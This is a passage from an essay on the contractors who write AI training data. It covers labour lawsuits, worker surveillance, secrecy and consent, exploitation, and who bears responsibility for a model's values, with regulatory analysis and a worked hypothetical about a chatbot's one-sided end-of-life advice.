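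In July, Morse (2026) reported on a proposed class and collective action in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs allege that a company that recruits people to train AI models misclassified thousands of college students and others as contractors while controlling their assignments, pay and methods. At the time, the court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of the whole group.

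Other vendors face similar claims. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over contractor status, unpaid queue time, screen monitoring and psychological harm from disturbing content. The settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true. Surge AI also faces class-action claims, and Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports three against Mercor in the seven months before its data breach.

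These disputes could affect the text. If control over someone's work is evidence that she is an employee, a vendor that wants to keep her as a contractor has a reason not to train her or supervise her closely. A rater at the vendor WeLocalize said that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it so they don't have to pay for it. In the survey, 56 percent of contractors got no pay for training time, compared with 10 percent of full-time employees. A contractor who skips an unpaid session on the guidelines might never learn that she may mention the sister's children. But the survey didn't compare the work of trained and untrained people, so this effect is a guess.

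Projects also end without warning. Bianet interviewed a man it calls Deniz, who had worked for Yandex, the Russian search company, on the same project for two years. He and 29 colleagues learned by email that it was over. AI companies have a reason to stop buying data that isn't improving their model, but that isn't a reason to deny people a paid notice period. When a team like this disbands, the answers its members worked out together for cases the guidelines didn't cover are lost, and the next team may settle those cases differently.

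Some contractors suspect worse motives. According to Futurism, Mercor workers alleged in November that the company had dismissed them and then offered them a different project at a much lower rate.

Fear of removal can affect writers who never lose a project. In the survey, 31 percent had been suspended, usually without pay, and only 14 percent found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. One Outlier worker was suspended for three months over a supposed rule violation before a manager had the suspension lifted. Suppose a contractor believes that each unusual moral answer carries a 5 percent risk of suspension. She would expect a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one suspension after 20 such answers, and if she has rent to pay, she'll start writing what she thinks the reviewer wants.

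The risk she imagines is that a company might welcome dissent and still get conformity because it hasn't told anyone how it decides on suspensions. The company could check for this by asking contractors the same questions before and after a wave of removals. No company has published such a test.

### Monitoring the writers

noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* announced five complaints that the Vienna-based privacy group filed against Scale AI on 27 October 2026. It sent two to the Austrian regulator and one each to those in France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to Reuters, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work on Outlier and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found it could turn the resulting file into a video of an entire work session. AFP's *Data rights group takes aim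 at AI platform Scale* adds the allegation that trackers from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook get access to workers' contact details.

noyb also objects to repeated face checks by the verification firm Persona. Four workers had asked Outlier for copies of their data, and the complaints say none got an answer.

Scale rejected the complaints the next day, calling them "unfounded and inaccurate" in Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. The company says it discloses its practices, obtains workers' consent and doesn't sell their personal data. It says it uses standard tools to prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that regulators had not established any wrongdoing by 3 November. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking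 of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) explains that no single regulator takes the lead because Scale has no main base in the European Union. Four authorities could therefore reach different conclusions.

A separate tool takes screenshots. Outlier's terms of August 2026 allow about one a minute on some projects and warn that they may capture private messages, according to the Czech report *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* on volny.centrum.cz. Scale says contributors opt in and switch the tool on themselves. Their consent matters, but it is less meaningful if refusing means earning nothing that day.

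Vendors do have trouble verifying who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European Outlier accounts. If a nurse sells her account, the buyer answers medical questions under her name, and the company's work in selecting her is wasted. A face check could prevent this, and a record of keystrokes could show whether someone typed an answer or pasted it. It's hard to see how sending a worker's contact details to an advertising network would do either. Whether a particular kind of monitoring serves such a purpose matters more than whether monitoring in general is good or bad.

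Monitoring may also make answers worse. A contractor who knows that someone may look at her screen might not message a colleague about a hard case or read a controversial page before writing about it. Bianet cites research by the American Psychological Association in which monitored employees were almost twice as likely to report that their job harmed their mental health. This is a correlation across jobs in general, so it doesn't show how monitoring changes training text.

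The Mercor breach shows another risk of collecting so much data. According to Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), an attacker compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used, on 27 March 2026, and a criminal group later claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's data. Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe is a law firm looking for clients, but Mercor confirmed the attack.

By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. They also allege that Mercor shared monitoring data with clients and used interviews to train AI models. Mercor strongly disputes the claims, which it calls speculative, and says it complies with the law. Meta paused its work with Mercor, so contractors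 could lose work as well as privacy because of an attack they could not have prevented.

### Consent when the client and purpose are secret

The secrecy that kept Katya from learning her client's name can also hide what the work is for. Tech Policy Press describes projects identified to workers only by a nickname and a brief description, and confidentiality agreements that workers must sign before they start. It cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation that found gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military through Appen, a large data-work platform.

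One defence of keeping the client secret is that the workers agreed to it, since they knew about the secrecy and could have declined. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), the philosopher Tom Dougherty argues that consent fails when someone hides a "deal-breaker", a fact that would have made the other person refuse. He was writing about sexual consent, but the idea helps here. Most contractors probably wouldn't refuse a job over whether the client is OpenAI or Anthropic, but some would refuse if their work had a military use. Agreeing to work for an unnamed client doesn't mean accepting every possible use of the work, particularly if the description suggests something harmless.

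A vendor could solve much of this without naming its client. It could tell contractors what kind of product they are helping to build, and promise that the client won't use their work for weapons or surveillance. The promise would be hard to check, but contractors would at least know what they had agreed to.

Secrecy might improve the text, since a contractor can't flatter or punish a client she can't identify. But to write a good answer, she may need to know how the model will be used. When a worried user asks the question about the sister, a chatbot can reasonably leave the decision to that user, but if the same model will help a welfare office choose whom to investigate, the contractor might want to say much more about false accusations.

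Confidentiality clauses also stop contractors from getting advice. An oncologist can't show a hospice doctor an answer she is unsure about. A worker who wants to warn the public about a guideline may have to break her contract, and one worker in the survey complained that the clauses hurt résumés. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites a report that a platform used by Google required workers to give up the right to take collective legal action.

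### Exploitation when both sides gain

Many people value this work. Respondents to the American survey liked working from home and choosing their hours, especially those with illnesses, disabilities or children to care for. One Telus worker said the job "could be perfect" if the employer fixed some of its problems. The 19 people who answered OpenAI's satisfaction survey for InstructGPT generally enjoyed the task, thought the pay was fair and appreciated how much the researchers communicated with them, though some found it repetitive. Fewer than half of the team responded, and OpenAI was asking about its own project. The 40 people on that team could also question the researchers directly, so their experience may not match that of the 5,000 people tagging videos.

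The defence of data work as a voluntary exchange starts with people who have few alternatives. In *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007), the philosopher Matt Zwolinski argues that a worker's choice of a bad job deserves respect because it usually shows that her other options are worse. Taking the job away leaves her with one of those options. One survey respondent couldn't safely work on a crowded campus because of long COVID, and a ban on data work would do nothing for someone in that position.

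In *Exploitation* (1996), Alan Wertheimer argues that one side may exploit the other even when both gain and consent. He discusses a tugboat captain who found a ship in danger and refused to throw it a rope for less than £1,000. The ship's master agreed and was better off for it, but the captain had taken unfair advantage of the master's situation. Wertheimer compares such a deal with the price the parties would reach in a competitive market, where neither could profit from the other's special predicament.

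By this test, a radiologist on $180 an hour has little to complain about in her pay rate. Oddly, the same may be true of a rater on $14. If thousands of people want the job, a competitive market could produce a low wage without anyone taking unfair advantage. Ruth Sample would find that too lenient on the employer. In *Exploitation* (2003), she argues that people can exploit someone by profiting from her need without showing her proper respect, even if they pay the market price.

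Wertheimer's test works better against hidden terms, because a competitive price depends on people knowing what they are agreeing to. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) describes a report that accuses Outlier of attracting workers with false promises of flexible, well-paid work. Scale replies that contributors know their rate before accepting a task. But they can't work out from an hourly rate how many hours they will wait between tasks. Le Bonniec told Reuters, "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available."

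Wertheimer also discusses a puzzle that favours the companies. An AI company does nothing wrong by not hiring a particular person. If she prefers a poorly paid project to no project, how can offering her one be worse than not hiring her? A plausible answer is that the company owes more to people whose labour it uses than to strangers, so a deal can leave her better off and still give her less than the company owes her. This gives a reason to doubt that any offer she accepts must be fair, though it doesn't determine the right wage.

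If vendors had to pay for waiting time, they would have a reason to stop recruiting three people for every job. The drawback is that some applicants would get no work at all. Those hired would have steadier hours and less need to race one another to each task, which would probably help the writers and improve the text.

### Paying people to automate their own profession

In the survey, 52 percent of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent thought it would replace their own. An analyst at Mercor said she was teaching a model to make a recruiter's hiring decisions. Another worker had rated AI answers about the rating work itself. Others disagreed, including a senior rater who thought AI could never truly replace her skills. These predictions are not evidence that jobs have been lost.

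Data work pays a few people but may lower the income of many more. Suppose 1,000 lawyers each earn $5,000 for training a model that later lowers the income of 100,000 lawyers by $1,000 a year each. If every contributor is equally responsible, each one's work costs the profession $100,000 a year, but her own share of that loss is only $1. If she refuses alone, the vendor hires the next applicant. Each lawyer therefore has a good financial reason to accept, even if all of them would be better off had everyone refused.

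This doesn't show that the work is wrong. The lawyers' lost income may be their clients' savings, and a tenant who couldn't afford a lawyer might get decent advice. People generally have no right to be free of competition. A lawyer who writes a popular guide to divorce also takes business from her colleagues, but the guide doesn't improve until it can do most of the job, and she usually keeps earning royalties. A contractor gets a single fee, which she often accepts because automation has cost her a job and she needs the money, as happened to Katya. The stronger complaint is about how companies divide the gains, and individual contractors have little power to bargain over that. A union or professional body could ask for continuing payments or help with retraining.

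Such a contractor might leave out her best tricks, or she might be proud of her profession and want the model to do it well. Both are plausible, and there are no measurements of either. A recruiter who held back might describe how to read a CV but not how she spots a promising applicant with a bad one. The model would then learn the routine part of the job and miss the part that most helps applicants who look weak on paper.

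### Refusing to write what one thinks is wrong

Some tasks are objectionable in themselves. *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026) reports that Outlier recruited experts in fields such as medicine and physics, supposedly to refine top AI systems, but its workers combed Instagram accounts, harvested copyrighted work and transcribed pornographic soundtracks. In other cases, the contractor objects to a guideline. For example, a company might decide that chatbots should always suggest talking privately to a relative before reporting them, and a contractor might think this helps people hide fraud.

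If a writer's role is to apply the company's view, she could regard herself as a speechwriter, who needn't believe every line. That works for a rule she merely thinks mistaken, but less well if she expects the answer to hurt someone, because a model may repeat it to thousands of people who won't know she disagreed. If the company wants her own judgement as evidence, it won't get it by telling her what to write.

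Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with a family and few job prospects, can take a post researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, someone more eager to do the research will get it. Williams objected to settling the question only by comparing outcomes, because that ignores George's connection to his own actions and convictions. A contractor's choice is usually less dramatic, but if she refuses a task, someone else may take it within seconds.

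A right to refuse tasks would protect a writer's integrity if she could use it without being penalized, but in practice she often can't. In the survey, 70 percent of respondents had been asked to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 11 percent said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. A Telus worker who had seen videos of people dying feared that opting out would leave no tasks at all. SOMO cites media reports that GlobalLogic workers lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. A company that wanted contractors to be able to refuse would offer them a paid replacement task and keep refusals off their records.

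Even a right to refuse tasks doesn't change the text by itself. Suppose 30 of 100 contractors object to a rule that answers must recommend a private talk. Every finished answer will recommend one, whether the 30 have to comply or can leave the work to colleagues. Refusing lets them keep a clear conscience, but the model learns the same thing. To learn from them, the company would have to ask why they refused and send their reasons to whoever can change the rule.

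## Who answers for the values in the model

If contractors' objections rarely reach the people who can change a rule, a user harmed by that rule is even less likely to reach them.

Suppose a woman's father has advanced heart failure, and his doctors have offered him a risky operation. She asks a chatbot several times what the family should do. It explains the operation, lists other treatments and suggests a second opinion, but never mentions that he could decline surgery and choose care to keep him comfortable. He has the operation and dies in intensive care three weeks later. When a friend tells her about hospice care, she complains to the AI company that the chatbot's advice was one-sided. The company asks the model 200 similar questions, and 160 of the answers leave out comfort care.

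Nothing the chatbot told her was false, and her father might have chosen the operation anyway. But she can reasonably ask who decided the chatbot should answer this way.

### From the AI company to the contractor

| Who | What they control | What they know | What others can hold them to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Policy, budget, choice of training data, testing, release | How the finished model behaves, but often not who wrote what | Its public promises, the law, its contract with the vendor |
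| Vendor | Recruitment, pay, monitoring, removal | Who the writers are, but not always what the client does with the text | Its contracts, labour law, privacy law |
| Project lead | Worked examples, answers to contractors' questions | Which cases the guidelines fail to cover | Her employer's instructions |
| Reviewer | Which texts pass, and with what edits | The draft and the guidelines, but rarely the effect on the model | Her targets and spot-checks of her work |
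| Contractor | The wording, and the advice where the guidelines leave room | Her own reasons, but often not the client's name | Honest work and confidentiality |

A contractor may know why she left out hospice care, but she can't change the rule she was following. The AI company can change the rule but may not know that anyone applied it to dying patients. The vendor talks to both, but it makes money by delivering texts that the company accepts, so it has little reason to pass on doubts about the company's policy.

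The daughter can complain only to the AI company, because she has never heard of the others. If a surgeon wrote one of the training answers, a medical board could discipline him for how he treats patients, but it probably wouldn't count an anonymous training text as treatment.

### When everyone has an excuse

Perhaps the policy team was thinking of people who ignore chest pain when it wrote "never discourage users from seeking treatment." The project lead used a curable cancer as the example for the rule. Contractors had eight minutes per answer, and a reviewer deleted a sentence about hospices because she thought it broke the rule. Each of them acted defensibly and can say someone else is responsible.

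When many people contribute to an organisation's decision, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about public officials. He argued that an official is still responsible for an outcome if her actions helped to cause it and neither ignorance nor compulsion excuses her.

By that standard, the contractor has a partial excuse, since she didn't know how the client would use her answer and could have lost the project by arguing. The company's excuse is weaker. It may not have known that its rule would affect dying patients, but it could have asked the doctors it was paying. Each person's responsibility also doesn't shrink as more people join in, just as neither of two people who hold a door shut to trap a third is only half to blame.

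In a *responsibility gap*, there may be nobody to blame, unlike the problem of many hands, where there are too many candidates. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of a learning machine can't fully predict or control what it will do, so it may be unfair to blame them, and there is nobody else to blame.

An AI company can't foresee every answer its chatbot will give, but this doesn't excuse it in the daughter's case. Death is a common subject, and the company could have asked its 200 questions before the release. It would have a better excuse if the fault appeared only in questions about a very rare disease, at least until the first complaint arrived.

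The daughter may want an explanation rather than someone to blame. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish a gap in blame from a gap in public accountability, which arises when nobody can explain to citizens why a system did what it did. A company that knows what happened can close the accountability gap even if no individual deserves punishment.

### Crediting the doctors with the company's choice

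The company might reply, "More than 200 doctors helped us develop our health answers." This could be true and still mislead her, because the company chose the doctors, wrote the rule about treatment, and decided which of the doctors' answers to use.

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2019) call this sort of move *agency laundering*, which roughly means handing a task to other people or to a machine in a way that hides one's own responsibility for the result. Coyne sees a similar risk when a company describes its contractors as independent experts or as representatives of the public but has them apply the company's own view. He calls this mismatch *misattribution*. Responsibility for harm then seems to pass partly to the contractors, although the developers have kept most of it.

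An outsider could check whether a company credits its experts honestly by looking for a case in which the two disagreed. If 150 of the 200 doctors had wanted the chatbot to mention comfort care and the company had kept its rule, the doctors would have been only advisers. They would share responsibility if the company had promised in advance to follow their majority. By the same check, OpenAI can say that it asked the public about its Model Spec, but not that the public decided.

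A company that publishes how often its experts disagreed, as OpenAI did for its mental health answers, also makes it harder to pass off its own choices as expert consensus. A reader who has seen those figures won't take "developed with clinicians" to mean that clinicians in general approve.

Chalkidis describes a milder version of the problem. He surveyed six model families and, for half of them, found nothing in the documents about who chose the objectives. He thinks that in many cases developers also shift some of the authority onto contractors by treating the contractors' combined choices as the objective, even though guidelines and training heavily influenced those choices.

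Companies can also shift responsibility for working conditions. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, which Chalkidis quotes, describes data work platforms as "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". That may accurately describe the contracts, but if the client's budget pays for only eight minutes per answer, the vendor can't give contractors half an hour without losing money.

### Does the company bear full responsibility?

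There is a strong case that the AI company is responsible for the values in its model. It writes the policy, chooses the vendor, tests the model, decides when to release it and earns money from it. Although a contractor can put a value into the data, the company can discard any text it dislikes, and only the company can put that value into the product.

A contractor who chose the worst medical answer on purpose would deserve blame, but the daughter would still be right to complain to the company. A hospital has to answer to patients for a nurse's mistakes, and can then take the matter up with the nurse. Similarly, a company could seek compensation from a vendor that let a stranger work under a cardiologist's name.

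The company is less responsible when someone else makes the decisive choice after release. If a private hospital bought the model and told it to recommend surgery whenever possible, the hospital should answer for that advice. The same goes for a firm that retrains an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). The original developer would still have to explain what the model did before these changes, and would need records to do so.

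Coyne accepts that a company disperses responsibility when it binds itself to the decision of a public panel, because it then has a reason not to interfere. The company would still answer for how it chose and informed the panel. If the panel approved a rule that plainly endangered patients, the company's promise to follow the panel's decision would be a poor excuse.

So the company should answer to outsiders for everything the model does as released, but others can also be at fault. A vendor that knowingly sets an impossible time limit deserves some of the blame, and it would have less reason to change if the company took all of it. A company held responsible for every bad answer might also stop its chatbot from discussing death at all, but that refusal would affect patients too, and the company would have to answer for it as well.

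### Finding the cause of the complaint

The company now wants to know why its chatbot leaves out comfort care. For each training text, it would need to have kept these records:

| Record | What it could show in this case | What outsiders can see today |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline version | Whether the rule about treatment changed the answers | Published principles, but rarely project guidelines, apart from leaks |
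| Source of the prompt | Whether most questions came from people with curable illnesses | A general description at best |
| Writer's coded identity | Whether a few people, or one profession, wrote most of the answers | Nothing for commercial data, though some research datasets include it |
| Reviewer's coded identity | Whether one reviewer rejected most drafts that mentioned hospices | Nothing |
| Edits | Whether a contractor mentioned comfort care and someone removed it | Nothing |
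| Time allowed | Whether contractors had time to consider more than one option | Only what workers report |
| Recorded dissent | Whether anybody warned about the rule | Nothing, unless a worker speaks out |

A coded identity is a label, such as "writer 417", that lets the company link one person's texts without showing her name to everyone who uses the data.

Keeping only some of these records can lead to the wrong answer. Suppose the training data contains 90 demonstrations about serious illness near the end of life. Surgeons wrote 60 of them and mentioned comfort care in 19 (32 percent). Other clinicians wrote 30 and mentioned it in 16 (53 percent). The company might conclude that surgeons care too much about surgery, and hire more nurses.

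If it had also recorded the guideline version, it would see this:

| | Surgeons who mentioned comfort care | Other clinicians who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule about treatment | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| After the rule | 4 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
| Total | 19 of 60 | 16 of 30 |

Surgeons and other clinicians mentioned comfort care equally often, in 75 percent of answers before the company introduced a rule discouraging mention of hospices and in 10 percent afterward. Surgeons' overall rate is lower only because they wrote more of the later answers. Hiring nurses would have changed nothing, because the rule would have discouraged them too.

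The edits could show whether contractors stopped writing about comfort care or reviewers kept deleting it. If contractors stopped on their own, the company should rewrite the guideline. If one reviewer deleted nearly all the passages on comfort care, the guideline may be fine and that reviewer may have misunderstood it.

These figures are invented, and real data would be messier. The company should also rewrite the affected answers, train a small model on them and repeat its 200 questions. If the slant remains, it may come from pretraining or from texts on other subjects, and no record of the contractors' work would show that.

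### What developers disclose

The daughter can't investigate this herself, and the companies' public documents wouldn't help her much. Chalkidis graded the documentation for the six model families from 0 to 4 on ten questions, including who set the objectives, how the developer chose its annotators and how it used their data. Only the documentation for GPT, Claude and Llama contained high-quality information, and that information came from early projects. Later documents contained much less or none.

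When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it described several tests for annotators and reported about 1.4 million comparisons. In the model card for Llama 4, in 2025, it mentioned only that it combined human-generated data from vendors with model-generated data. OpenAI described its contractors for InstructGPT but gave no comparable details for GPT-4 or later models. Of the six families, only Claude has public preference data, which Anthropic collected in 2022.

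AI companies were also franker in the early documents about who should decide. Anthropic argued in its 2022 paper that the decision shouldn't be left only to researchers, and raised the possibility of an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise. OpenAI admitted in its GPT-4 report that its choice of outside researchers probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already worry about. Chalkidis found that later documents don't repeat such concerns.

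Secrecy is one explanation for the decline, but he also suggests that companies may have little new to report, or may now rely mostly on data written by models. Newer documents concentrate on test results, new abilities and attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. In the most recent ones he read, developers don't explain how they use human data, or whether they use it at all. His survey ends with GPT-5 in August 2025, so it can't show whether developers have become more open since.

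### What vendor contracts prevent

Even a developer that wants to publish its data may not be allowed to. Nathan Lambert worked on preference training at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, when open-source developers were racing to reproduce ChatGPT. His team planned to buy data from leading vendors and share it with other researchers. In Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, he recalls that legal discussions delayed some releases and stopped others. As he describes it, the vendors could still decide how buyers used the data after selling it to them.

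Lambert also says that Meta's team wanted to reveal the training data for Llama 2 but that its lawyers refused. The claim is second-hand, though it fits Meta's failure to publish the data.

His team knew it wouldn't have complete information about the workers' pay and conditions. He admits that this wasn't the main topic of discussion, because the need for an open alternative to ChatGPT seemed so urgent. As a precaution, the team asked for workers in the United States, who cost more. But a higher price doesn't guarantee decent treatment, and American workers have also waited for tasks without pay.

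This is one buyer's experience from an early stage of the market, and Interconnects doesn't reproduce the contracts. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars with a vendor can presumably negotiate better terms than Hugging Face could. If such a company says its vendor won't allow disclosure, an outsider should ask whether the company ever requested permission.

### What the law requires about the data

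The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the records the daughter needs. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template covers fine-tuning and alignment as well as pretraining, so it includes text written by contractors. But companies mainly have to list sources and broad types of data, which helps copyright holders more than patients. They don't have to disclose who wrote the text or what guidelines the writers were given.

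The Act also requires technical documentation, available to regulators on request, that describes how the company obtained and selected its data and what it designed the model to optimise. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the documentation must also describe alignment and fine-tuning. An official investigating the daughter's complaint could use these provisions to ask about the rule on medical treatment. However, the Act doesn't specifically require companies to keep old guidelines, edits or objections, and the public has no right to read the documentation.

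California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. They must disclose whether they bought or licensed any of the data and describe the types of labels in it. The law counts fine-tuning as training. A developer could comply by stating that it bought conversations with quality ratings, without mentioning doctors, vendors or the eight-minute limit.

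A court might uncover more than either summary provides. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product and let judges order a company to disclose evidence. They apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The daughter would still have to persuade a judge that one-sided advice makes a chatbot defective and that the advice contributed to her father's death. Nobody knows yet how courts will decide such cases.

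### What the law requires for the writers

The EU Platform Work Directive is about workers rather than data, but it could make it safer for them to disagree with a client. It applies to services that organise paid work at a customer's request through a website or app and use automated monitoring or decisions. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, online work counts, and the platform can be based anywhere if the work takes place in the EU. A Californian vendor that tracks contractors in Milan would probably be covered.

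The law presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls her work, whatever her contract says, and the platform has to prove otherwise, as Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains. The directive also gives workers a right to human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. A nurse whose account a vendor suspended after she kept mentioning hospices could demand that a person review her case. She could also discuss a hard question with colleagues more freely, because the directive bars platforms from monitoring private conversations.

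Most of these rights don't exist in practice yet. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report. Elsewhere, a contractor generally can't rely on the directive against a private company until her country acts. Governments can be fined for delay. The EU's top court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late with a separate directive on whistleblowers, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

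The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted the first treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained. The treaty covers online work such as data labelling, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Unlike the EU directive, it contains no presumption of employment, according to Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work*.

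The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) would let workers request a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm their access to work. It also calls for a review when such a decision leaves them unpaid or suspends their account. It takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, so it can't bind anyone before June 2027.

The treaty also barely covers the AI company. Where middlemen are involved, each country must divide responsibilities between the platform and the middleman. The company that orders the data is usually neither, because under the ILO text it is the "recipient or requestor" of the work. It may have written the guidelines and paid for only eight minutes per answer, but the duties fall on the vendor. Poland's draft law under the EU directive has the same focus. It goes beyond the directive by extending the presumption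 of employment to middlemen, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026), but a client that only buys the finished text isn't a middleman.

Neither the directive nor the treaty requires anyone to tell a contractor what her text will train a model to do. Both could still help the company's investigation indirectly, because contractors who can challenge a suspension have less reason to hide their objections.

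### Whistleblowers who are not employees

A contractor who believes a guideline will harm dying patients might want to tell a regulator or a journalist. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at companies that develop the most advanced models. But it covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and mainly when they report catastrophic dangers, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would not protect a contractor who complains about hospice advice, because the contractor is not a covered employee and the complaint is not about a catastrophic danger.

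Federal trade secrets law gives her some help. Since 2016, it has let people, including contractors, disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't stop the vendor from dropping her or cover disclosures to a newspaper.

The EU's whistleblower directive is broader. It forbids retaliation against self-employed people and suppliers' workers as well as employees, and the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act. The contractor would need reasonable grounds to believe that what she reported was true and fell within the directive's scope. The directive might not protect her for reporting a guideline that leads a chatbot to neglect comfort care, because such a guideline may be unwise but legal.

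### Voluntary standards and audits

Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include large AI companies, publishes guidelines for buyers of data work. They recommend paying at least a local living wage, running a pilot before a project starts, and giving workers clear instructions and a way to ask questions. A pilot might have shown that the eight-minute limit was too short, and a nurse could have sent in a question about hospices. But the guidelines are about fair and well-run projects, so a company could follow all of them and still ignore her objection.

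Google has said that all the data it collected for the first Gemini model met Google DeepMind's own best practices, which it based on the organisation's work. Chalkidis calls such statements broad and found no information on how Google trained or screened the annotators, so readers can't tell how Google applied those practices.

Researchers have also proposed standard forms for describing a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, includes questions about who collected the data and how much they earned. *CrowdWorkSheets*, by Mark Díaz and colleagues (2022), adds questions about annotators' perspectives and how a project handles their disagreements. From these forms, the company would have learned that surgeons wrote two-thirds of its end-of-life answers. But the forms describe a dataset as a whole, so the company could have blamed the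 surgeons. It needed a record for each text to discover that the rule was at fault.

An outside auditor could inspect those records without publishing them. She could choose 60 texts at random and ask the company for the guideline, edits and time limit behind each one. If 5 percent of all texts lacked a complete record, she would have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one gap. She should also interview contractors without the vendor present, because contractors who are afraid to object will leave no record of dissent.

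An auditor who could test only the finished model would confirm that 80 percent of the answers leave out comfort care, as the daughter had suspected, but would not learn why.

### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

AI companies object that guidelines and data are valuable secrets, and some are. If a vendor published its gold answers, applicants could memorise them. If it published an expensive set of prompts that current models fail on, a rival could copy them. But it's hard to see what a rival would gain from learning how a chatbot should talk about hospices. OpenAI released its full instructions for InstructGPT and still became one of the largest AI companies. A company could publish ethical rules of this kind, show the gold answers only to an auditor, and let a court see whatever a case requires.

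The law may make this harder. The ILO convention requires governments to protect platforms' "commercially sensitive information" but doesn't define the term, so a vendor could try to claim that it covers its guidelines.

The privacy objection is more serious. "Writer 417" may be easy to identify if she is the only palliative care doctor on the project, and a record of her objections could hurt her chances of getting more work. A company could ask an independent body to keep the list that connects codes to names. It could store objections separately from performance scores, and publish figures for a profession only when at least ten of its members took part. If she later asks the vendor to delete her data, the vendor could erase her name and keep the code, although her style or opinions might still identify her.

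Cost is the weakest reason for a large company not to keep these records. Vendors that track keystrokes and mouse movements already record how long people work and what they type, and could store the guideline version automatically. If writing down objections added an average of 30 seconds of a contractor's time per text, at $60 an hour, it would cost 50 cents per text, or $50,000 for 100,000 texts. That is 0.5 percent of a $10 million contract. Investigating the objections would cost more, but the company would need to investigate only the serious ones.

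A small developer would have more trouble. Lambert thought that doing data work in-house would probably help a buyer keep to its values, but that the buyer was unlikely to have the money and time. A law could require full records only from companies that spend above a set amount on human data. Smaller buyers might still get these records, because a vendor that has built a record-keeping system for its biggest clients could include records in every delivery at little extra cost.
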